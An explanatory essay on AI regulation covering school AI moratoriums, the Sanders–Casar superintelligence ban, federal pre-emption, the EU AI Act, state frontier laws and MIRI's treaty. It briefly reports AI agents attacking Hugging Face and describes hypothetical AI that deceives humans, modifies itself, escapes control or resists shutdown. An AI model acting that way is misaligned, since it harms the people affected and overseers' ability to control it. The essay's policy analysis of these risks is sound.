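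## What happens when a rule covers AI as a whole?

A school that wants pupils to ask a chatbot to explain long division can't easily stop them from asking it to do their homework. In the first week of September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States decided to keep most or all of their pupils away from generative AI for now.

### Chatbots in schools

New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and its schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, announced a one-year moratorium on student use of generative AI through eighth grade, when pupils are about 14 (News 12, *New York City schools ban student use of generative AI*, 2026). It covers about 600,000 children, or two-thirds of the city's pupils, according to Gould's *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (2026). The plan Gould describes still allows assistive technology for children who are disabled or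 learning English. High school students may use AI for a few purposes, such as preparing for a career, but teachers cannot use it for grading.

Los Angeles went further and included students of every age. Software now blocks all generative AI tools on students' district-issued laptops and tablets. *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026) reports that this surprised both parents and the school board. The district had been enthusiastic about AI not long before, and in March 2024 it launched its own AI learning platform, Ed, which later failed (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*).

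Both districts had already blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and begun to relent within months, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). By May 2023, New York's chancellor at the time was ready to "embrace" it. When the districts made these first decisions, almost nobody had tested how chatbots affect children's learning.

There is more research now, but most of it can't answer the question. Walker, Fesler and colleagues run an archive at Stanford University that held 1,686 papers on AI in schools at the end of June 2026. Only 52, about 3%, used methods that could test cause and effect. In the others, if pupils who use a chatbot get better marks, that may be because keen pupils are more likely to use one.

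*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a November review by AI Hub for Education, covers the 52 papers, up from 20 in the March edition. ("K-12" means kindergarten to the end of high school.) Only five of the new studies tested AI with students in American schools, and the March edition included no such studies, so the reviewers warn against applying the results to American schools in general.

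Results depended on what the AI did. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, although neither use helped consistently. In March, AI Hub for Education had also found more promise in tutoring programs that reason step by step than in general chatbots, and more in AI for teachers than in AI for students. Teachers who planned lessons with AI saved time without making the lessons worse. *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning* (Langreo, 2026) reports that the child's age and the skill being learned also matter.

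Despite these findings, there is a good case for a simple ban while the evidence is this thin. A teacher with 30 pupils can't see whether each screen shows an explanation or a finished essay. Blocking a chatbot completely is also much easier than filtering out essays while allowing explanations. A nine-year-old who lets a machine write for her misses practice she needs, and her teachers may not notice until much later. Stanford Report's *What happens to learning when AI does the thinking for us?* (2026) describes this risk of skipping the struggle through which students learn, but adds that handing over some mental work can give them more room to explore ideas.

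District leaders also have reason to distrust good news about AI. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) reports that a later review found fatal flaws in several large research syntheses that were favorable to AI. A superintendent who relied on those syntheses could have bought an expensive product that didn't help students. Waiting a year does little harm to a nine-year-old, and the district can reverse the decision to wait.

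The argument is weaker for a 17-year-old in Los Angeles, who may have only a year of school left. LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) reports mixed reactions among education experts and students. The ban blocks tutoring programs as well as chatbots that write essays, and it can't stop students from using AI on their own phones. Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*, points out that students can keep using AI at home without a teacher to guide them. He says neither policy is a blanket ban. He is right about New York, which distinguishes pupils by age and need. Los Angeles mainly distinguishes by device, a distinction that has little to do with how children learn.

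If every younger pupil in New York goes without AI for a year, the city will have nobody to compare them with, so waiting will not produce evidence by itself. The city could instead let a few randomly chosen schools use a tutoring program that refuses to give answers, and compare their pupils with the others on a test in June.

### A ban on superintelligence and its "precursors"

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban artificial superintelligence, which does not exist yet, so they have to define it without an example. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an outline of their bill, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. In the bill they introduced on 23 September 2026, it has to beat people at most tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A system that could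 plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity also counts.

Casar described it a third way in Grabien's clip *Dem Rep. Casar*, as AI so powerful that people can no longer control it or turn it off. These definitions don't always cover the same systems. A program that did most mental work better than people but always stopped when told to would be illegal under the bill and would not fit Casar's description.

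Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders cited the attack on Hugging Face by more than a thousand OpenAI agents. If the two sponsors are right about the danger, a law that applied only to a finished superintelligence would come too late. So the bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as any that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, such as a system's ability to help design biological weapons, deceive humans and modify its own functions.

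Del Schlangen makes the main objection in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), arguing that by the sponsors' own account the bill would outlaw what frontier laboratories are developing now. The bill bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the traits it lists. When Sanders and Casar announced it, they said that today's models can already hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the list. Schlangen also cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models have been improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI used in research.

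He seems to be right about the wording, and the problem may extend beyond frontier laboratories. A poker program deceives humans whenever it bluffs. A court might decide that bluffing at cards could never lead to superintelligence, but the programmer wouldn't know until it ruled. The ban on possession could also apply to someone who downloaded a capable open model to look for security holes in her own company's software.

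Casar answers that the bill would not pause all AI, and he has spoken warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. He is right, since a program that predicts protein shapes has none of the traits that Roll Call mentions, but this doesn't answer Schlangen, who is talking about general models. Casar could better reply that the bill covers frontier models on purpose, because he and Sanders want to stop their development for now. Their bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (single steps of arithmetic) until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules. After that, developers would need the government's approval.

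But then a pause alone would achieve most of the intended effect, and engineers can measure its limit. The precursor list is much vaguer, and people who misjudge it could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare that maximum to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and Schlangen notes that reckless violations count as well as deliberate ones. Unlike somebody enriching uranium for a bomb, who knows what he is making, an engineer who trains a better programming model can't be sure beforehand whether it will "greatly" accelerate research.

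Some people who build these systems support the bill anyway. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors and shares their fears, but wanted "a more measured approach". The bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

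In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he hoped some Republicans might support. It would leave most uses of AI untouched. But the original bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it, so he would still have to say how much help from AI is too much. Legislators could borrow a measurement like METR's, although it detects a speedup in research only after it has happened.

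### Blocking state laws in general

In spring 2025 House Republicans tried to make an equally sweeping rule in the other direction. They added a provision to President Trump's large tax and spending bill that would have barred enforcement of state and local AI laws for ten years. CSIS's *AI in the “Big Beautiful Bill”* discusses the provision, which *double podcast drop on ai safety* calls dystopian.

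Lawyers call this pre-emption, because federal law takes the place of state law. Its supporters argue that a start-up can't afford to follow 50 different sets of rules, and that the United States will lose ground to China if start-ups have to try. They also say that AI would still have been subject to the law. The House text spared laws that apply to everyone, so a state could have prosecuted a fraudster who used a chatbot. But states and cities could not have enforced rules written specifically for AI, such as New York City's requirement that employers have some hiring software audited for bias.

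The Senate turned the proposal into a condition on federal money, then rejected that clause by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. In September a Republican congressman tried again with the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), which combines a national plan for AI with a temporary moratorium on certain state laws. As of its last recorded action, in December, the bill had not moved beyond committees.

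That month Trump turned to an executive order. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order depends on judges ruling against the laws or states backing down. In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress for a national framework that would override many state laws, with exceptions for matters such as protecting children.

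The states have continued to regulate AI developers. California's law on frontier developers has been in force since January 2026, Illinois passed one in July, and by November New York had opened registration for developers under its own law.

Supporters of pre-emption have a reasonable complaint about state laws on frontier models. A company sells the same model in every state, so if California demands a safety test, it decides what Texans can buy, even though Texans can't vote there. The complaint is weaker when a law covers how a local employer chooses staff. A moratorium treats both kinds of law as the same, though its supporters often accuse AI's critics of lumping different things together.

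What replaces the state laws also matters. A moratorium alone gives companies uniformity without protecting the public, while a national safety rule could do both. In June 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed a bill to help copyright owners find out whether developers had trained models on their work, but even that narrow measure had not advanced beyond introduction.

### Sorting by risk in Europe

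The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024. It covers AI as a whole but sorts uses into risk tiers, and the legal duties in each tier depend on how much harm a system can do.

| Tier | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; reading emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons | Nobody may sell or use it |
| High risk | Software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or assesses people for loans | Control risks, keep records, let people oversee the system, and check it before sale |
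| Transparency | Chatbots and deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters and most video games | None beyond existing law |

The EU's AI Act separates many systems that a blanket rule would lump together. It does not apply to AI that scientists develop and use only for research, so a laboratory could use a program like AlphaFold freely. The Act would class a hospital's sepsis alarm as high risk if the alarm counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The police may not scan crowds for faces in real time except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child. Searching stored photographs for faces is classed as high risk. Driverless cars mostly fall under the EU's separate rules for vehicles.

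General-purpose models don't fit into tiers based on use, because one model can have uses in every tier. Legislators gave the developers of these models separate duties. Every developer must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of what the model was trained on, and most must also document how it works. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it for dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

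Engineers usually estimate training operations by multiplying the number of weights in a model by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training text, and then by six. For a model with 100 billion weights and 16 trillion tokens, this gives:

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.6 × 10¹³ = 9.6 × 10²⁴

That is just below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would be 1.02 × 10²⁵, just above, though nobody would notice much difference between the two models. Any numerical limit, such as a speed limit, has this problem. It is worse here because the amount of computation is only loosely related to danger. A developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers and give it much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the computation. The computation a model uses to reason after its release doesn't count at all.

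Still, a developer can work out the number before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also move the threshold or apply the rule to a smaller model that seems dangerous, and a developer above the threshold may argue that its model is harmless. This flexibility makes the rule less arbitrary, provided the Commission has people who can judge the arguments.

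Sorting uses by risk has also proved difficult. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the German organisation appliedAI examined 106 AI systems that companies were using. It judged 18% to be high risk and 42% low risk, and could not classify the other 40%. It was working from a draft of the law, and the final version has clearer exceptions. But the Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on what counts as high risk, so companies had to keep guessing.

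A system can also change tier without anyone changing the program. Suppose the owner of a small hotel pays for an ordinary chatbot to answer guests' emails, then uses it to rank 80 applicants for a job at reception. She has turned it into a high-risk system and may now have the duties of the company that makes one, though she is unlikely to know this. There is a good reason for the rule, since a bad ranking by a chatbot can hurt applicants just as much as one by specialised software.

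When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated that the maker of a high-risk system worth about €170,000 would pay €6,000 to €7,000 to comply and another €3,000 to €7,500 to have the system checked, together 5% to 9% of its value. A study for the Commission found that companies without a formal quality management system would face a much larger expense, €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. A large manufacturer probably has one already or can spread the cost over 50 products, but a start-up with one product can't spread it. Both estimates are rough because they were made before the law's final text.

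The timetable has slipped too. The prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine those models' developers in August 2026. Most high-risk duties were due to start that month, but the technical standards that explain how to meet them were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices.

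Companies could hardly have followed unfinished standards. But hiring software is already in use, and a duty that starts at the end of 2027 doesn't help an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects in 2026. A blanket ban would have protected him sooner, because it wouldn't have required working out which programs to allow, but it would also have banned the hiring programs that work well.

### Large developers in California and New York

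California and New York passed much narrower laws. They apply to companies that build frontier models, and they address catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills dozens of people. Other laws cover harms such as biased hiring programs. California's SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

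The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computation for training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after the legislators agreed to changes that brought it close to California's law, including a revenue test. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

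| | EU AI Act, systemic risk | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Sanders and Casar's pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | More than 10²⁵ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ or more |
| Developer's revenue | Any | Over $500 million for the heaviest duties | Over $500 million | Any |
| Main consequence | Test the model and reduce its risks | Publish a safety framework | Publish a safety framework | Stop until new rules exist |
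| Time to report a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | Not applicable |

A revenue test spares universities and start-ups, but it works only if danger grows with sales. Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI, announced in 2024 that his new company, Safe Superintelligence, would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, and investors gave it billions of dollars. Such a company could train one of the world's most powerful models with no revenue. New York's original test would have covered it once it had spent enough. California's law would partly cover it, because smaller frontier developers there must still report serious incidents and publish some information about their models.

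The duties are light. A company has to publish and follow a safety framework, but it writes the framework itself. The fine for a first violation in New York is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Defenders can reply that publication lets outsiders compare what companies promised with what they did, and that California also protects employees who report a danger. Illinois has gone further. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up his state's law on independent oversight of AI companies, according to ABC News.

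These laws can also be used to test the complaint about 50 sets of rules. A developer that discovers a serious incident has three days to tell New York and about 15 days to tell California. It will need a lawyer who knows both deadlines, which is a small expense for a company with $500 million in revenue. The complaint would be much stronger if two states required different tests of the same model, or if one required a safeguard that another banned.

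## When is an all-or-nothing position justified?

California's law on frontier developers and the EU's AI Act both fall somewhere between leaving AI alone and banning it. A law between those extremes can still be a bad one, and extreme positions sometimes turn out to be right.

### The truth need not lie in the middle

Philosophers use the term "argument to moderation" for the mistake of assuming that the truth, or the best policy, must lie between two opposing views. For example, if one doctor thinks a lump is cancer and another thinks it is a harmless cyst, half a course of chemotherapy is the wrong treatment either way.

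The midpoint also depends on who takes part in the debate. Yudkowsky puts the chance that AI will kill us at 99.5%, and a sceptic puts it at 0%, so the midpoint is about 50%. If Yudkowsky left the debate and the highest remaining estimate were 20%, the midpoint would drop to 10%, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI.

A dictionary of argumentation by ICAR, a French linguistics laboratory, gives a version of this argument in which politicians say that a policy must be good because both the far left and the far right attack it. Amodei could say the same about his plan for pacing AI, but bad plans can also draw criticism from every side, as his has. The dictionary also describes the opposite appeal, to radicalism, in which speakers stress urgency, a new start and loyalty to principle, but this appeal is no better as evidence.

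A middling forecast can still be sensible if you have no idea which expert to believe. Suppose one expert says there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and another says 95%. A common way to score forecasts is to square the error, so a lower score is better. If no catastrophe happens, the experts score 0.0025 and 0.9025, an average of 0.4525, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25. If a catastrophe does happen, the experts' scores swap, but their average and the 50% forecast's score stay the same. Splitting the difference is therefore better than picking an expert at random, but worse than finding out which of them has good reasons.

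*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty for MIRI that would halt the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. It argues that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, because governments already take strict measures against risks that are hundreds of times less likely, as in the nuclear industry. This case for a ban doesn't depend on the near-certain doom that MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, predict, so showing that they are overconfident isn't enough to answer it. But most governments that strictly regulate nuclear power also allow it, so the comparison supports strict rules more directly than a halt.

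Absolute wording is also easy to criticize, because a single exception can make a claim false even if the policy behind it is sound. *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It imagines copying the brains of a few clever, cooperative people into computers and running billions of copies at 100 times normal speed. Together they might count as a superintelligence by the book's definition, without killing anyone. The writer does not think a superintelligence is likely to be built this way.

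### Is a ban on superintelligence a ban on AI?

Many people the press calls doomers don't hold an all-or-nothing position. Yglesias points out that nobody calls supporters of utility regulation "electricity doomers". But Yudkowsky and Soares do want a ban, so it matters what they would ban.

They have refused to make it a ban on AI in general. In *Keep the Coalition Large*, part of their book's online resources, they describe people who urged them to oppose AI art and robotic weapons too, because "anti-AI" is a simpler message than "anti-superintelligence". They want support from people whatever their views on self-driving cars, drone warfare or AI in schools. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union considered each other a terrible threat but still set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow because nuclear war threatened them both.

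This argument is mostly about tactics, and Yudkowsky and Soares set aside whether AI art is good for society. But the halt they propose does distinguish between systems, and might exempt narrow ones such as AlphaFold. Scher and colleagues explicitly allow self-driving cars and other AI for specific applications, and would let people keep using existing general models.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, also calls for a narrow prohibition, which would cover only superintelligence and last until there is both a scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". An introductory paragraph begins by saying that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity". The institute's press release adds that such tools could help solve humanity's most pressing problems, and complains that companies are pursuing something more dangerous without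 broad public consent.

Someone could sign this statement and still use a chatbot every day. It is vaguer about how the ban would end. It doesn't define a scientific consensus or say who would decide whether there is one, so the ban could last five years or forever.

The proposed bans cover much more than the superintelligence they aim to prevent. In *Resources for Chapter 13*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for a long global ban on "advanced AI development". MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft treaty begins with an article against developing or deploying superintelligence, but inspectors can't measure a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, so the treaty limits computation. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². They chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. The treaty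 would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. California's law on frontier developers starts at 10²⁶, a hundred times the treaty's threshold for prohibition.

Other people who want to stop superintelligence would draw the line elsewhere. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them would make it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of computation. The highest limit, 10²⁷ operations, is 1,000 times MIRI's, which is the lowest. Two people could agree that only superintelligence should be illegal and still disagree about whether to allow many of the best models of 2025.

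A fixed limit also gets weaker with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 with only 10²⁴ operations after:

log 4 / log 3 ≈ 1.26 years

That is about 15 months. They therefore also want to ban research into better training methods, although they concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They would also require anyone with more than 16 top-end AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a monitored facility.

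So these campaigners want to prevent something specific, but some of their methods are closer to a blanket ban. MIRI's treaty would let a hospital keep its sepsis alarm, but a university that wanted to train a large language model to help translate rare languages would face the same limit as a company racing to build superintelligence.

### Decisions with no halfway point

In the Bible, two women claim the same baby and King Solomon offers to cut it in half. ICAR cites his judgement to show that people can't split everything down the middle. A decision about a dangerous AI system may be similar, because a company either creates the system or doesn't. If the system could escape control as soon as it existed, rules about how customers may use it would come too late.

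MIRI's treaty relies on this reasoning. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* compares the treaty with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the nuclear powers promised not to help other countries get nuclear weapons. According to the annotations, a promise of that kind would be too weak for superintelligence because a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once". The world has so far survived nine countries having nuclear weapons, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it would not survive one superintelligence.

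A halt in only some countries may just shift the work to other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. Competition between companies and between the two countries makes a simple pause increasingly hard to imagine, according to *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, Stanford HAI's account of a September 2026 discussion among Stanford researchers.

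Whether a partial halt reduces the danger depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose five companies are each about to build a superintelligence, and each has a 5% chance of losing control of it. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one company loses control is:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 22.6%

If four of the companies stop, the danger falls to 5%, a large improvement even though the fifth carries on. But suppose all five use the same training method, and the 5% is the chance that this method has a fatal flaw. Then the danger was 5% from the start, and stopping four companies only changes when the disaster would happen. MIRI assumes a shared flaw, since it attributes the danger to the way everyone now trains AI.

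Even so, a choice that is all-or-nothing for a company can leave a government with many options. It can decide how large a training run may be, who may start one and what tests the last model has to pass first. MIRI's treaty has a middle zone, between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, where developers may train models if the authorities approve. Scher and colleagues also suggest introducing the treaty in stages, beginning with transparency, because they accept that the political will for all of it doesn't exist yet. They fear that a pause of about five years would be too short, but say it might still reduce the risk substantially, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that partial measures are useless.

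### Nuance as an excuse

Starting in the 1950s, American tobacco companies responded to evidence that smoking causes cancer by calling for more research. This sounded like a reasonable position between panic and denial, and it helped them delay regulation for years. Calls for nuance about AI could also delay regulation, even when they come from people with better motives.

The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks the view of AI as normal technology is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and admits to sharing the wish. This proves little, because people can also enjoy believing that they live at the most important moment in history. The post's better points are that a low risk can still deserve priority, and that many failed predictions of sudden change don't show that the next one will fail. If they did, no change could ever be bigger than the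 ones before it.

One way to tell whether someone is being careful or stalling is to ask what evidence would change their mind and when they will look at it. New York's moratorium on AI in schools lasts one year, after which the city has to decide again. Someone who only promises to "monitor developments" hasn't set a date or committed to anything.

All-or-nothing demands can be an excuse for inaction too. A legislator who insists that only a worldwide treaty would help has a reason to vote against an audit law that could pass this year. Distinguishing between AI's risks can also speed up action. A city can bar its police from arresting people based only on a face match without first deciding whether superintelligence will kill everyone.

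### The cost of delay

People who hold the rescue position also object to inaction. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Andreessen wrote that any slowdown in AI would cause deaths, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) replied by asking who seriously wanted to slow down AI in medicine, and pointed out that AI might also end lives. The concern about slowing medical AI is harder to dismiss now, because MIRI's treaty would spare specialised medical programs but stop companies from training better general models, which medical researchers also use.

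In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for his warnings about extinction, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of the disease. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and without an enormous advance in medicine, everyone now alive will die too.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If a well-behaved superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, each person's chance of dying in a given year would be about 0.07%, and the average life would last another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Building it now makes the average remaining life longer if:

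(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%.

This limit depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, so that they had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, doubts the medical promise. She told the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit, that the idea of a superintelligence curing cancer doesn't withstand scrutiny, although she thinks AI could be revolutionary for medicine if people build it the right way. Her employer campaigns against superintelligence, but the slowness of clinical trials supports her argument.

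Bostrom accepts some delays, whereas Andreessen's remark about murder seems to oppose them all. Bostrom works out how long it is worth waiting while safety research makes superintelligence less dangerous. He usually recommends going ahead as soon as possible when the initial risk is low, and waiting for less than ten years when it is higher. Long waits make least sense if safety research is very fast, because a short wait is then enough, or very slow, because extra years achieve little. In many of the cases he considers, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Scher and colleagues would object that the danger may begin before deployment.

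A simpler calculation shows that the disagreement depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of extinction. At 170,000 a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the 8.3 billion alive. Suppose superintelligence would have prevented every one of those deaths. A year's delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Someone who thinks a year of safety research would cut the risk from 10% to 8% should therefore want the delay, but someone who thinks it would cut the risk only to 9.5% should not.

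This sum and Bostrom's both leave out people not yet born, and including them changes the answer enormously. Bostrom (2003) calculated that a utilitarian who counts future people should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce the risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe by one percentage point. A reply to critics in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, apparently by Bostrom, says that he would not, all things considered, endorse the view that only existing people count. He thinks it may be part of a more complicated view, and worth studying for that reason.

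That doesn't satisfy Häggström, who replies in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom is responsible for which calculation he chose to publish first. Häggström also doubts that many people would risk dying in an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he thinks the average person would find even a 1% risk absurd. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a blanket prohibition, which is too much even for him.

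Asking for consent is reasonable, but a delay also affects people who never agreed to it. A woman with two years to live might accept a risk that her healthy grandson would refuse, and neither can choose only for themselves.

### When a partial measure beats both extremes

Both camps weigh how AI could benefit people against how it could harm them. With a few assumptions, one can work out when a policy between full development and a ban is better than either.

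Let *B* be the benefit of full development, and let *D* be the expected loss from catastrophe, which is its probability multiplied by how bad it would be. A partial measure gives up a share *c* of the benefit and removes a share *r* of the expected loss. The options are worth:

- Full development: *B* − *D*
- Partial measure: (1 − *c*)*B* − (1 − *r*)*D*
- Ban: 0

The partial measure beats full development if the danger it removes outweighs the benefit it gives up, so *rD* must be more than *cB*. It beats a ban if the benefit it keeps outweighs the danger it leaves, so (1 − *c*)*B* must be more than (1 − *r*)*D*. It is therefore the best of the three only when:

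*cB*/*r* < *D* < (1 − *c*)*B*/(1 − *r*)

A value of *D* can satisfy this only if the left side is smaller than the right, meaning *c*(1 − *r*) < *r*(1 − *c*). This simplifies to *c* < *r*, so the measure has to remove a larger share of the danger than of the benefit.

Suppose that *B* is 100, and that a law requiring developers to test their models removes a fifth of the benefit and three-fifths of the danger, so *c* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.6. The law is the best option if *D* is between about 33 and 200. Now suppose that one country pauses alone. It gives up half the benefit but removes only three-tenths of the danger, because its rivals carry on, so *c* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.3. This pause is never the best option, because *D* would have to be both above 167 and below 71.

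| Expected loss *D* | Full development | Testing law | One-country pause | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 72 | 36 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 40 | −20 | 0 |
| 300 | −200 | −40 | −160 | 0 |

The testing law and the pause both lie between the extremes, but only one of them is ever worth choosing. A government that tossed a coin before each training run and cancelled half of them would lose half the benefit and remove half the danger. Then *c* would equal *r*, and the policy could never do better than the better of the two extremes. To beat both, a compromise has to target the dangerous work, so that it removes a larger share of the danger than of the benefit.

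People near the poles think *D* lies outside the range in which a partial measure is best. Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligence. If he is right, the expected loss from superintelligence is close to zero, whatever other harm the companies do. At the other pole, if extinction would be a loss of 10,000, even a 10% chance of it makes *D* 1,000, far above the point at which a ban beats the testing law. But a better testing law, one that removed 95% of the danger at the same cost, would beat a ban until *D* reached 80/0.05, or 1,600. MIRI doubts that any such law exists, because it thinks tests on weak systems reveal little about strong ones.

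No one knows the true value of *D*, because it depends on three open questions listed in Kraus's review in Lawfare: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. A government that can't answer these might think *D* is equally likely to be 20 or 300. If it knew *D* was 20, it should allow full development, and if it knew *D* was 300, it should ban it. But its average estimate is 160, which makes full development worth −60, a ban 0 and the testing law 16. The testing law is therefore its best choice, even though people who are sure of either number would reject it.

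The benefit *B* is just as uncertain, and it should include only what people can't get another way. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* recommends blocking the path to uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence while building many other forms of AI. The more good those other forms can do, the less people would lose from a ban on superintelligence.

The formula also assumes a ban works perfectly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government might secretly build superintelligence despite signing the treaty. If a ban left a fifth of the danger, it would be worth −0.2*D*, which is −60 when *D* is 300. The testing law, at −40, would then be better even for someone very worried. Rivals can weaken the testing law in the same way, so its *r* might be much lower than 0.6.

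Finally, the government in this example has to make one permanent decision, but a real government can sometimes wait and learn more. If the government could find out whether *D* was 20 or 300 before it chose, it would get 80 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 40. That is 24 more than it would get from the testing law now, so it should wait if the delay would lower that average by less than 24.

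A government that stops AI development can restart it later, but if it lets development continue, it may not get another chance to stop it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues in its online resources that people can't wait and see, because nobody knows where the critical thresholds are. Scher and colleagues add that AI chips will spread while governments wait, making them harder to track. But stopping could also prevent people from learning what they need to know. If Amodei is right that researchers learn little about dangerous models from weak ones, a government that halts AI early could wait ten years and still not know whether *D* is 20 or 300.

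## Can people on opposite sides be brought closer?

A government that doesn't know how dangerous AI is might hope that experts will settle the question among themselves. A long conversation should bring the experts closer if they disagree because they have misunderstood each other, but it may change little if they understand each other and still expect different futures.

### Eight weeks of argument

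In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran a tournament in which the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. The participants had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not spent enough time on the case for AI risk.

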